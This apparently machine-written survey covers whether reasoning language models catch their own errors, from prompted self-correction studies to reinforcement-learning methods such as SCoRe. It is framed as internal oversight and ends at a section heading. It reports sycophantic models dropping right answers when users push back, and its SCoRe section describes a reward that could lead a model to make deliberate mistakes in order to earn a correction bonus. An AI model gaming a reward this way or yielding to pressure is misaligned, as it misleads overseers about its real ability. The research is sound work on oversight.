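# Self-Verification and Self-Reflection in Reasoning Models as Internal Oversight

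## What it means for a model to check its own work

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a text. It writes by picking one token after another. Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of existing text, which yields a base model, and then train it further for particular uses. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The chain of thought is the text it produces while working towards the answer. OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published the training method for its own, R1, in January 2025.

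In their chains of thought, reasoning models sometimes interrupt a calculation with "wait" or "hmm", go back over an earlier line, and then either continue as before or change approach. These passages provide some internal oversight if they catch and correct mistakes, but they mislead anyone who is reassured by them if they are only a habit of language. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that argues reflection keeps reasoning from collapsing, as well as work that finds it often superficial and of no help to the result.

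### One step of training

Most reasoning models get much of their ability from outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's sampled solutions for a correct final result, regardless of the steps. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced.

A single step goes as follows. The training program takes a problem with a known answer and has the model write a group of solutions to it, with enough randomness that they differ. An automatic checker compares each final answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The program then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the solution's advantage:

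advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Finally, the program adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens in solutions with a positive advantage more probable and tokens in the other solutions less probable.

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. With six right, the advantages would be +0.58 and −1.73. Rare successes and rare failures therefore have the largest advantages, with opposite signs. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model doesn't change. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that with k right answers in a group of G, the update is √(k(G−k))/G times the difference between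 the average parameter change that would make a right solution more likely and the average change that would make a wrong one more likely. That multiplier is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group. From recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous and so produce no update. Variants of the method skip the division by the standard deviation or discard unanimous groups, but they use the same reward.

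No term in that reward measures checking. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolution Reasoner* that the same advantage applies to every token of a solution, so intermediate steps get no credit of their own. If one of the two right solutions above contains "wait, let me check that" and then a pointless recalculation of a correct line, the recalculation gets the same +1.73 as the line that solved the problem. If one of the six wrong solutions contains a check that caught a real error, followed by a mistake in the last line, the check gets −0.58.

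Some of this averages out over many groups. A kind of passage that makes right answers more likely will appear more often in rewarded solutions and spread, while one that makes no difference gets pushed up about as often as down. So this training can in principle produce real checking, to the extent that checking improves final answers. It does little to remove checks that have no effect, because they don't lower the reward as long as the answer is right. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's reasoning training rewarded correct final answers and the format of the response, and the model's well-known reflective passages arose without any reward of their own.

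### Reflecting, judging and repairing

People use three terms interchangeably in ordinary speech, and much of the dispute about reasoning models comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

Self-reflection is text in which a model reconsiders its earlier work, whether or not anything changes. It usually opens with a reflection marker such as "wait". Reflection is confirmatory when it leaves the answer unchanged, and corrective when it turns a wrong answer into a right one. Self-verification is the model's judgement of whether its own answer or step is correct. In self-correction, the model replaces its own wrong answer or step with a right one. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice of calling self-correction intrinsic when the model has no outside feedback, whether from people, search, running code,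 other models or an answer key. A model that repairs its answer after a failed software test has shown that it can use a test result, but it may be unable to find the mistake alone.

Models that detect more of their errors do not always correct more of them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that the older model GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and corrected 26.8%, while a Claude model in the same experiment detected only 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. A model can correct more errors than it detects because, when asked to revise, it can also rewrite answers it never marked as wrong, and some of the new answers will be right. The number of corrected answers is therefore poor evidence of how well a model identifies its errors.

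Judging a checker requires both its hit rate, the share of wrong answers it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of right answers it flags. A checker that approves everything has no false alarms, but it also catches no errors. It would still be 80% accurate if 80% of the answers were right.

### What self-checking would do for oversight

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. An earlier definition, from 2016, emphasized making good use of limited human attention. Both difficulties are present when a model writes a forty-page proof or a week's worth of code overnight, because few people could judge the work and those people don't have the time.

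Most proposals bring in outside help. One splits a hard task into pieces that people can judge, then combines the judgements. Another has models debate each other in front of a human judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether these schemes work for loosely defined research tasks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

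Internal oversight, in which a model checks its own work or conduct, would partly make up for the limited time people have to review outputs. The model could check every output at its own speed, with access to the whole chain of thought, and if it flagged doubtful answers reliably, people could focus their review on those. This would mainly help catch honest errors, because a self-report from a model that is trying to deceive its supervisors is worth little.

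But self-checking may miss even honest errors, because the same network writes the answer and checks it. The false belief or missing knowledge that caused a mistake is still there during the check, and may make the mistake look right.

There is fairly strong evidence that models are more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models that read images answer questions about medical scans. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh session, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how hard each error was to catch, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 text models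 on nine sets of problems. Checking brought the smallest gains when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger gains when it checked those of a model from the same family, and the largest when it checked those of a model from another family. The more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more wrong answers the checker accepted.

Lu and colleagues raise a second possible explanation for their result. The strongest models in their sample already wrote phrases like "let me check" while solving (in 96% of outputs for the Qwen3 family, against 1–2% for older ones), so there may have been few errors left for a further check to catch. That would explain the small gains, but not the leniency towards similar solutions.

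A model can be excellent at spotting random errors but poor at spotting its own, so tests of self-checking have to use the model's own mistakes rather than planted ones, as *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues. Repeating a check with the same model or a closely related one also adds less than an independent check would. Using a different model is not a permanent solution, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that different models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

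The same network can reach a different verdict when it checks its work. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists advantages a checker can have over the author, even with identical parameters: a narrower question, several finished attempts whose disagreements show where to look, and new evidence from a lookup or a recalculation. A reasoning model reviewing its own chain of thought can narrow the question, or try a second approach and compare the results, but it can't look anything up unaided.

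### When checking is easier than solving

People usually expect self-checking to help because checking an answer often takes less work than finding one. Solving an equation can take many steps, but checking a solution only means putting the number back in and seeing whether the two sides agree. A Sudoku solver has to search through a vast number of possible grids, while a checker reads each row, column and box once. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes the general argument that solving requires a search and checking does not. Anyone with a checker can build a solver by proposing candidates and testing each, so the two differ in how much computation the search takes. The P versus NP problem in computer science is whether such a search can be avoided in general.

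Results for language models fit this when the check is mechanical. Stav and colleagues tested five models on SAT, a puzzle that involves assigning true or false to variables so that a logical formula comes out true. Testing an assignment is much easier than finding one. When the models reviewed their answers without outside feedback, they removed about two thirds of the errors on average and turned at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

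*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and had mathematicians grade all 1,860 steps, which took over 500 hours. Each model then graded its own steps. On nearly every problem, the share of steps a model graded correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. This is encouraging, but the bar is low, because a model that marked every step as correct would have equal shares. A higher grading share shows only that the model flagged more incorrect steps than correct ones. Weaker models in the same study did mark almost every step as correct.

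The advantage of checking disappears for several kinds of question. To check a factual answer, such as who signed a treaty, a model needs the same knowledge it needed to answer, and Lu and colleagues found smaller gains from checking on tests of knowledge than on mathematics and logic. *The Future of Facts* (2026) disputes that the advantage disappears entirely for facts, and finds that it depends on how often a fact occurs in the training text. The advantage also disappears for questions about images. Jin and colleagues had their models check answers to the medical questions by solving them again without seeing the first answer. In 79% of the cases where the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it.

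Checking an answer is sometimes harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of producing two networks of points and lines that differ in structure. This is easy to do by drawing one with more lines than the other, but deciding whether two arbitrary networks have the same structure is a hard problem. When a question has many correct answers, the solver can choose an easy one, while the checker must be able to judge any answer it is given.

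### The arithmetic of a second look

Suppose a model answers a set of questions with accuracy p and then checks itself. It flags wrong answers at hit rate h and right answers at false-alarm rate f. It rewrites what it has flagged and leaves the rest alone. A flagged wrong answer comes out repaired with chance r, and a flagged right answer comes out spoiled with chance b. Accuracy then changes by

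(1 − p)hr − pfb

The first term counts the wrong answers the model corrects, and the second counts the right answers it makes wrong. A fairly good checker might have h = 0.5, f = 0.1, r = 0.4 and b = 0.6. At an accuracy of 0.8, 20 of every hundred answers are wrong, and the model flags 10 of them and corrects 4. It also flags 8 of the 80 right answers and makes 4.8 of them wrong, so accuracy falls by 0.8 points. At an accuracy of 0.5, the same checker flags 25 wrong answers and corrects 10, and flags 5 right answers and makes 3 of them wrong, so accuracy rises by 7 points. The checker helps the weaker solver more because that solver has more wrong answers to correct and fewer right ones to lose.

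The break-even point is p = hr/(hr + fb), here about 0.77. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) calculates the chance of a right answer to a single question over many rounds of checking, assuming that each round sees only the latest answer and that the two conversion rates stay fixed. The chance converges to the break-even point whether it starts above or below it.

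Both outcomes occur in measured cases. The figures below, from Stav and colleagues, are percentages of all questions. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model and task | Before | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 65.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 12.75 | 13.25 | 34.5 |
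| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 85.1 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed many of its answers on the BBEH questions, but its accuracy stayed the same because it introduced about as many errors as it corrected. Reporting only the 12.75% of questions it corrected would have made it look like a success, in keeping with the early enthusiasm for self-correction that controlled tests in 2023 dampened. Gemini was a strong solver and still gained a little, because it changed only about one in 29 of its right answers to wrong ones.

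A checker that is bad at correcting answers can still be useful for flagging doubtful ones. In the example at 80% accuracy, the model leaves 82 answers unflagged, and 72 of those (88%) are right. Someone who trusted only the unflagged answers and checked the other 18 themselves would be better off than with no checker. This holds whenever the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate. Lu and colleagues call the difference between the accuracy of accepted answers and the accuracy of all answers the verifier gain. It also limits what a system can achieve by drawing new answers until the checker accepts one.

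The formula holds the four rates fixed as p varies, but in practice they change with p. A strong solver's remaining mistakes tend to be the hard ones. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the most accurate model, from DeepSeek, got 94% of the problems right and corrected 16.7% of its errors, a smaller share than the weaker models did. That is one corrected answer per hundred problems, and changing one of the 94 right answers to a wrong one would cancel the gain.

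## Prompted self-correction and its controlled tests, 2022 to 2024

Before there were reasoning models, developers had to prompt language models to check their work. Several methods from 2022 and 2023 did this with ordinary prompts, and their developers reported gains in mathematics, programming and dialogue. Controlled tests soon showed that much of the gain on reasoning problems had other causes.

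### The early methods

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models answer questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was true. The larger models' estimates were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers they rated 70% likely to be true were right roughly 70% of the time. This suggested that models had some usable information about their own errors.

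Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from December 2022, applied self-criticism to a model's behaviour. The model responded to a harmful request, criticised its response using a written principle, and rewrote the response. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewritten responses.

*Self-Refine* (2023) describes a general version that needs no training, only one model and three prompts:

answer₀ = M(task)

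feedbackₜ = M(task, answerₜ)

answerₜ₊₁ = M(task, answerₜ, feedbackₜ)

The same model, M, performs every step with a different instruction, and the loop repeats until it meets a stopping condition. In one example, the model makes a flat reply about table tennis more engaging, and in another it makes a piece of code more efficient.

Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, adds a memory of failed attempts. After each failure, the model writes a note on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. In games and programming, the feedback that an attempt had failed came from the game or from running the code. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, that in one question-answering test this feedback came from the answer key.

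### With and without the answer key

The answer key mattered a great deal. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested models on three question sets where earlier work had reported large gains. GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA has 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The third set was 100 questions from HotpotQA, which the models had to answer by combining several facts from memory.

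Each round followed the usual pattern, in which the model answered, reviewed its answer and wrote feedback, then answered again with the feedback in view. The model went through at most two rounds. In one version, the program compared each answer with the key and stopped as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers. GPT-4's scores on the two larger sets come from samples of 200 questions.

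| Model and test | First answer | Unaided, round 1 | Unaided, round 2 | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

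These scores are out of date, because both models are years behind current ones and neither was a reasoning model. The comparison between the two versions of the experiment is still relevant.

When the answer key determines when to stop, the model never revises a right answer, so accuracy can't fall. The model also learns from the key when it is wrong, which helps a lot on a multiple-choice test. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. If a model responded to each wrong answer by picking at random among the options it hadn't tried, it would find the right one within two rounds half the time, which would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% with its written feedback, so nearly all of the gain could have come from guessing.

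Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. In one successful case, a woman needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't turn up. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the absent quarter and then also multiplied by 0.75. On review, it identified the double counting and corrected $18 to $24. In another case, it correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When asked to find problems with that answer, it claimed the calculation was wrong and gave an incorrect total.

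The instruction to "find problems" implies that there are some, so Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wordings on two other models. GPT-4 Turbo scored 91.5% on the mathematics problems before review and between 88% and 91% after it, depending on the wording and the round. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5% after two rounds. No wording raised either model's accuracy above its initial score, but the size of the loss varied a lot. GPT-4 lost a net 13 of 200 mathematics problems in the main experiment, while GPT-4 Turbo lost only one with the mildest wording. The results are better evidence that unaided review didn't help than that it always does harm.

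### Unequal compute and weak first prompts

Reviewing an answer takes extra computation. One simpler way to use that computation is majority voting, also called self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. Huang and colleagues compared it with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with a single response. Three copies debating for two rounds produced nine responses and scored 83.0%. Majority voting scored 82.5% with three independent responses and 88.2% with nine. Most of the benefit of debate therefore seems to have come from having several attempts to choose from.

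Huang and colleagues' remaining objection was to the first prompt. One of the tasks in *Self-Refine* was to write a text containing 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly say that the text had to include all of them, while the feedback step asked the model to look for missing ones. *Self-Refine* reported that the correction loop raised coverage from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues changed the first prompt to tell GPT-3.5 to include "ALL" the words, it covered 81.8% in a single call. Running the correction loop on those texts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

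Kamoi and colleagues found similar problems in *Self-Refine* and Constitutional AI. In some *Self-Refine* tasks, the worked examples in the first prompt were wrong for the task, while the later prompts had suitable ones. In Constitutional AI, the first prompt didn't ask the model to avoid harm, so the revision could improve on the first response just by following the new instruction. They argue that self-correction should start from the best first answer the available resources allow, so a system that searches the web to correct an answer should also have been able to search before giving it. This criticism doesn't apply to Constitutional AI as a way of producing training data, since Anthropic needed better responses and got them. Huang and colleagues also suggest that models may judge whether a response is inappropriate better than whether an argument is sound.

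### Finding an error and fixing it

A model that fails to correct itself may be unable to find the mistake or unable to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that change places. For four of the tasks, at least three people without special expertise marked the first wrong step in each chain, and they almost always agreed. A program marked it for the fifth task.

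Models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% accuracy when it judged one step at a time. PaLM 2, the only model judging its own work, reached 24.7% at best. When models judged every step separately, they found more of the real mistakes but wrongly flagged more of the chains that had none. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra judgement is another chance for a false alarm.

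The researchers tested repair by telling PaLM 2 where the first error was. The model rewrote that step, with some randomness so that the new version would differ, and then continued to a new answer. Depending on the task, this corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when the step was picked at random. Knowing the location clearly helped, but the paper's phrase "can correct them" is generous because more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong.

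Some right answers also became wrong, because a chain can contain an error and still reach the right answer, and rewriting the error may change that answer. On the task with shuffled objects, PaLM 2 corrected 43.9% of wrong answers and turned 6.7% of right answers wrong. At those rates, a model that started at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, and one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%. Accuracy would fall for any model that started above about 87%, even with perfect information about where the errors are.

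Tyen and colleagues simulated less reliable error-finders and estimated that, on most tasks, the method must locate errors correctly about 60–70% of the time to gain more than it loses. They also trained a small model to find errors, which beat PaLM 2's prompted attempts on four of the five tasks but did not locate more than 38% of the errors on any task.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models locate their errors better when they write their reasoning as separate thoughts rather than one continuous text. They can then return to the last thought before the error and continue from there. This raised accuracy by 15–31% when an outside judge checked whether the answer was right. Without the judge, it matched or beat methods that rewrite the whole response.

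### GPT-4 on puzzles and plans

Self-correction should work well on puzzles whose answers can be checked mechanically. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on four such tasks. Game of 24 involves combining four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring involves colouring points so that no two connected points match. Blocksworld requires a sequence of moves that rearranges stacked blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with obscure names for the objects and actions.

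GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it in a separate query. If it rejected the solution, it tried again with the criticism in its prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions, a conventional program that is always right judged the solutions instead. The table shows the percentage of 100 problems solved for each task, and the share of correct solutions that GPT-4 rejected in a separate test.

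| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 judges | Program judges | Fresh attempts, program judges | GPT-4's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 | 20.7 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 | 95.8 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 | 15.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 97.1 |

On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct solution and then produced worse ones. It judged solutions with an accuracy of 72.4% and 79.6% respectively, about what it would have scored by rejecting everything (76.4% and 79.4%). Its written criticisms were also unreliable. It cited connections that did not exist in the graph, and sometimes calculated that an expression equalled the target of 24 but still marked it wrong.

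In the column for fresh attempts, GPT-4 received the original question each time, with no criticism or record of earlier failures, until the program accepted a solution or 15 attempts had passed. It did about as well as with feedback. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains came mostly from many guesses and a reliable checker, and that the content of the feedback hardly mattered. This fits three of the tasks, but on Blocksworld GPT-4 solved 87% when the program identified the first faulty move and 60% when it reported only that the plan was wrong.

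Blocksworld is also the exception to the general failure of self-criticism, with a gain of 15 points. GPT-4's judgement collapsed in Mystery Blocksworld, where checking a plan takes the same steps, so the difference probably comes from how familiar the words were. Stechly and colleagues had argued that the classical gap in difficulty between solving and checking is irrelevant to a model that mostly retrieves approximate matches from its training data. This was a fair reading of GPT-4, but it fits newer models less well, because Stav and colleagues measured large gains on logical formulas in 2026.

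### "Are you sure?"

A request to review an answer also hints that the answer may be wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly models react to that hint. They asked ten models questions with a fixed set of possible answers, challenged each answer, and recorded whether the model kept it. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

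The wording of the challenge made a large difference. "Are you sure?" alone led to changes in 27.3% of cases and a loss of 8.1 points. Adding "I don't think so" before it raised these figures to 57.3% and 22.9 points. Since neither version contains information about the question, the additional changes were a reaction to the user's apparent opinion, a tendency known as sycophancy.

After "Are you sure?", the models abandoned wrong answers more often (36.4%) than right ones (24.8%). Accuracy still fell because most of the first answers had been right. GPT-4 was better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. Averaged over all the challenges, it abandoned 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points.

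Laban and colleagues then trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on invented conversations, half of which called for keeping the original answer and half for changing it. Before training, the model apologised in 61% of conversations. Training on a single task and a single challenge nearly eliminated the apologies but increased the loss of accuracy from 9.5 to 17.3 points, so how often a model apologises is evidently a poor guide to how well it reconsiders its answers. Training on a more varied mixture of conversations cut the loss to 3.8 points.

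### Where prompting works

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the literature up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. Models could usually improve an answer if they had reliable feedback, so the main difficulty was producing that feedback. It could come from outside sources, such as test results, or from training on large collections of examples.

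Kamoi and colleagues allowed exceptions for tasks where checking is unusually easy. If someone asks for politicians born in New York, the model can verify each name on its list with a separate question. They also put Game of 24 in this category, because anyone can check whether an expression equals 24. That was too optimistic for GPT-4, which rejected a fifth of the correct expressions in Stechly and colleagues' tests.

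Newer evidence suggests that self-correction helps more when answers are easier to check. Stav and colleagues had two strong models rate about 23 kinds of reasoning problem by how easy their answers are to check, and the ratings correlated with the average gain from self-correction (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Gains were negligible or negative on problems such as recommending a film, which offer little to verify and need little reasoning. Kamoi and colleagues caution against reading too much into the early failures of self-correction, since most of those experiments used simple feedback prompts and better prompts might have improved the results.

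### A rerun at equal cost

Stav and colleagues didn't compare self-correction with other uses of the same computation, but Mirzaei (2026) did in *Sample More, Reflect Less*. Mirzaei tested seven methods on 150 questions from each of two mathematics tests, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each method's accuracy was compared with that of majority voting at the same number of generated tokens, counting the method's criticisms. The methods were significantly worse than voting in ten of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. Only two of those ten differences remained significant after a stricter correction for multiple comparisons. Still, methods in which the model always inspects its own output scored below voting in all 18 of their comparisons.

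In five of the six combinations of model and test, *Self-Refine* fell behind voting because its revisions brought no net gain in accuracy. It ended with exactly the same accuracy as a single chain of thought, after generating about five or six times as many tokens. Voting with the same number of tokens would have added between 3.6 and 6.3 points.

Mirzaei also tested judging separately by having each model write eight solutions and pick the best, then comparing its pick with the most common answer among the eight. For the two smaller models, the most common answer scored 5.3 to 17.3 points higher than the model's pick. For the largest, the gap was 2.0 points on one test and 1.3 on the other, too small to distinguish from chance. The gap was smaller mainly because the largest model's pick differed from the most common answer less often. When they differed and exactly one was right, the model's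 pick was right at most a third of the time.

Reflexion scored relatively well with the smallest model because it never reflected. The method tries again only if the model judges its answer wrong, and this model approved every answer it gave, although only 46% were right on the harder test. Without retries, the method used few tokens. The final score does not show this, and Mirzaei recommends that developers report how often such a method intervenes.

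These results are limited because the models are small and were not trained to reason at length. A cap of 1,024 tokens also cut off some answers, and on the questions from the harder test that every method finished, the largest model's own choices beat voting by 2.7 points. Voting works only when separate attempts can produce the same answer, so it has no obvious equivalent for essays and does little for puzzles with many valid solutions. In Stechly and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's score from a vote among 15 attempts was within two points of its single-attempt score on all four tasks.

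### Recovery within a single response

All these methods ask for a review after the model has finished answering, whereas a reasoning model reconsiders while it is still writing, without being asked. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven models. They let each model begin a solution, planted an error in the first 100 tokens, such as a misplaced decimal point or a changed quantity, and had the model continue as if the text were its own. In one case, the planted text used an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the problem had given 1.2 and continued with the right figure.

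DeepSeek-R1 recovered almost completely, solving 89.3% of GSM8K problems after an error in its own opening, compared with 96.4% undisturbed. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no special training in long reasoning, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the three smallest models fell from around 90% to around 10%. Silver and colleagues interpret the partial recovery of ordinary models as a sign that reinforcement learning amplifies an existing ability. QwQ 32B Preview, another reasoning model, solved 66.4% when the disturbed opening was its own, but only 24.0% when a different model had written it. Its self-checking seemed to depend on the text being in a familiar style.

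These results qualify the 2023 conclusion but don't overturn it, because planted errors don't represent a model's own errors well. Rereading the question was enough to reveal the wrong overtime rate, for example. Researchers call models' tendency to overlook their own errors the self-correction blind spot.

A right final answer doesn't prove that the model corrected an error, either. In a similar experiment, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) classifies how responses continue after a planted error. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases, carried it through to a wrong answer in 28%, and reached the right answer without repairing the faulty step in the remaining 45%.

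## Reinforcement learning for self-correction, from SCoRe to DeepSeek-R1

Prompting alone rarely made models correct themselves, so developers turned to training. In September 2024, Google DeepMind described a way to directly reward a model for turning wrong answers into right ones. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that reflective passages had become more common in a model it rewarded only for right answers and a prescribed format. Google DeepMind's evidence was a count of answers that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, while DeepSeek's was a count of reflective words.

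### Why imitating corrections failed

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave Google DeepMind's models two attempts at each problem. After the first attempt, they told the model that there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found. They gave the same instruction whether the first answer was right or wrong, so the model had to judge whether anything needed changing. The researchers used an answer key to calculate rewards during training, but the model had no help from the key in the tests.

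The main test was 500 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. Before any self-correction training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% right on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second.

An obvious remedy is fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples. Kumar and colleagues had the model generate two-attempt transcripts and made examples from them in two ways. STaR keeps only the transcripts in which a wrong first attempt leads to a right second one. Pair-SFT joins a wrong solution to a separate right solution of the same problem, producing a correction the model never made. They also tried each method with extra examples in which both attempts were right. The table compares these methods with SCoRe, the reinforcement learning method the researchers developed next. Figures are percentages of the 500 problems.

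| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, extra right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, extra right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

STaR's examples always begin with an error, so the model got no practice in keeping a right answer, and it changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. The extra examples solved that problem but halved the number of corrections, and with Pair-SFT they eliminated corrections entirely. Kumar and colleagues compared the text of the two attempts and found that the fine-tuned models often copied the first one unchanged, which they call "behaviour collapse".

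The other problem was distribution shift. The examples contain mistakes the model made before training, but training changes the mistakes it makes. To measure this, the researchers had the Pair-SFT model revise both stored first attempts by the original model and its own first attempts. As training went on, it got better at correcting the stored attempts and worse at correcting its own.

The same thing happened in programming. Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success rate at repairing faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the trained model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points. Anyone who tested it only on the PaLM 2 programs would have wrongly concluded that it had learned to correct itself.

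### Why a reward for the second answer was not enough

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model trains on its own current mistakes. Kumar and colleagues first tried a plain version that rewarded the model when its second attempt was right. Both attempts became more accurate, but the difference between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answer on the second attempt.

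The model can earn full reward on the training problems in two ways. It can learn to improve on its first attempt, or it can learn to get the first attempt right and then repeat it. Only learning to improve helps when the first attempt at a new problem is wrong, but the reward does not favour that strategy.

SCoRe changes this in two stages. Stage I rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model. The penalty is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. With its first attempts held in place, the model can earn more only by improving its second ones. Stage II rewards both attempts, with a much weaker penalty, and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

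bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 if the first and second attempts, respectively, are right and 0 if they are wrong, and α was 10 in the experiments. The second attempt therefore earns 11 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and −10 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

A bonus this large could encourage a model to make a mistake on purpose and then fix it, since a wrong attempt followed by a right one earns 11 in total, while two right attempts earn 2. Kumar and colleagues credited each attempt only with its own reward, so a deliberate mistake lowers the first attempt's reward by a point and earns it none of the bonus. When they let the first attempt share in the second attempt's reward, with α reduced to 1, the model again stopped correcting itself.

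### What SCoRe gained

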